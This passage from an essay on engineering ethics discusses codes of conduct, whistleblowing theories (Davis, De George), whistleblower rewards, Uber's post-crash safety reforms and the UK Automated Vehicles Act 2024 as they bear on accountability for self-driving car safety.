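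In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis argues that engineers should follow such a code because they need one another to follow it. An engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous design is safer in her job if the next engineer would refuse too. Davis's main example is the Morton Thiokol manager whom a colleague told to put on his management hat before *Challenger* flew. Managers properly weigh safety against cost and schedule, but the company had put an engineer in that position so that someone would judge by engineering standards, and he stopped doing so when deciding on the launch. Davis and his colleagues later interviewed engineers and managers at a number of companies and found that the two groups usually talked until they agreed, and that managers seldom overruled engineers on safety.

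The code is of limited help in choosing sensors. Many people who write driving software belong to no engineering society, and most American states do not require engineers who work for manufacturers to be licensed. Even engineers who accept the code may disagree about how to apply it. Karpathy argued for dropping radar partly on safety grounds, and an engineer who wanted to keep it could have been just as sincere. The code does not settle which of them is right, but it does forbid engineers from approving a car they believe is unsafe in order to meet a launch date.

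If managers ignore the warning, the engineer has to decide whether to go public. In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), an article about the Ford Pinto, the business ethicist Richard De George argued that whistleblowing is permissible if three conditions hold: the product threatens serious harm to the public, the engineer has reported the threat to her superior, and, if nothing changed, she has tried every channel inside the company, up to the board. He thought it becomes a duty only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change. He concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public about the Pinto.

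Robbie Miller met the second condition and had begun on the third, but Herzberg died five days after he sent his email. When dangerous cars are on the road every night, someone can be killed before an employee has tried every internal channel. The fourth condition is even harder to meet in a dispute about sensors. An engineer may be convinced that removing radar will kill people, but the evidence is a small difference in crash rates, and the data belong to the company. Few impartial observers would be sure she was right, so De George would almost never require her to speak out.

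Davis attacked the theory more directly in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Whistleblowers usually suffer badly for speaking out, often do so too late to prevent anything, and rarely change the company. A duty that applies only when someone can prevent harm without too much personal sacrifice would therefore apply to hardly any of the whistleblowers we admire. He suggested that the duty comes from complicity. On this view, an engineer who believes her own work contributes to a serious wrong should reveal it so as not to be part of it, even if she doubts it will help. This explains why the engineers who built a faulty warning system have a stronger duty than an accountant who overhears them talking. It gives less guidance about the accountant, who might be the only one with the documents.

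Rewards can offset some of what employees risk by speaking out. American law lets NHTSA share 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with people in the car industry who report safety violations, if the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. A large reward also gives a whistleblower her own motive, so investigators should treat her claims as cautiously as the company's and check her documents.

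### Naming someone in advance

A firm can avoid much of the argument about blame by deciding beforehand who must answer for what. After the crash, Uber created a safety department that did not report to the people developing and testing the cars, and hired specialists to lead it. This corrected an obvious conflict of interest, since the head of operations had both run the cars and judged whether to run them. But a named safety officer helps only if she can keep a car off the road. Without that power she becomes another moral crumple zone, an employee who is there to take the blame.

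Uber also began to let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Such a request is more useful if the company has to write down its answer. If the carmaker in the voting example had recorded B's and C's reasons, an executive who read them would have seen that two of the three reviewers wanted to keep the radar. After a crash, the record would show who knew what. Companies have a reason not to keep one, because a claimant's lawyer may read it aloud in court, and Viscusi found that jurors can punish a company for having analysed a risk at all. Courts and regulators could weaken that incentive by treating a missing record as worse evidence against a company than a damaging one.

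Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish its new safety management system. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, which would then be responsible for meeting that deadline.

Britain has gone further and put named responsibility into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for a self-driving car before the government will authorise it, and the car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. The company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have given them. The penalty is heavier if the deception concerned a danger that led to a death or serious injury. Prosecutors can also charge individuals, including the person the company has nominated to answer for the information and senior managers who knowingly allowed the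 offence. Naming that person beforehand makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, as Forkner's lawyers did in the Boeing case.

The Act also limits the moral crumple zone, because the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. This protection would not have covered Vasquez, whose job was to supervise an unfinished system, and it does not cover someone using driver assistance. The Act restricts companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving, to reduce confusion between the two.

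Almost none of this has been tried in practice. In June 2025 ministers said they would bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots from the spring of 2026. On that timetable, there are no authorised cars for the offences to apply to yet. The offences also concern what a company discloses, not which sensors it chooses. A carmaker that fitted no radar and told the authorities honestly what its cameras miss in fog would commit no offence, though the government could refuse to authorise the car.
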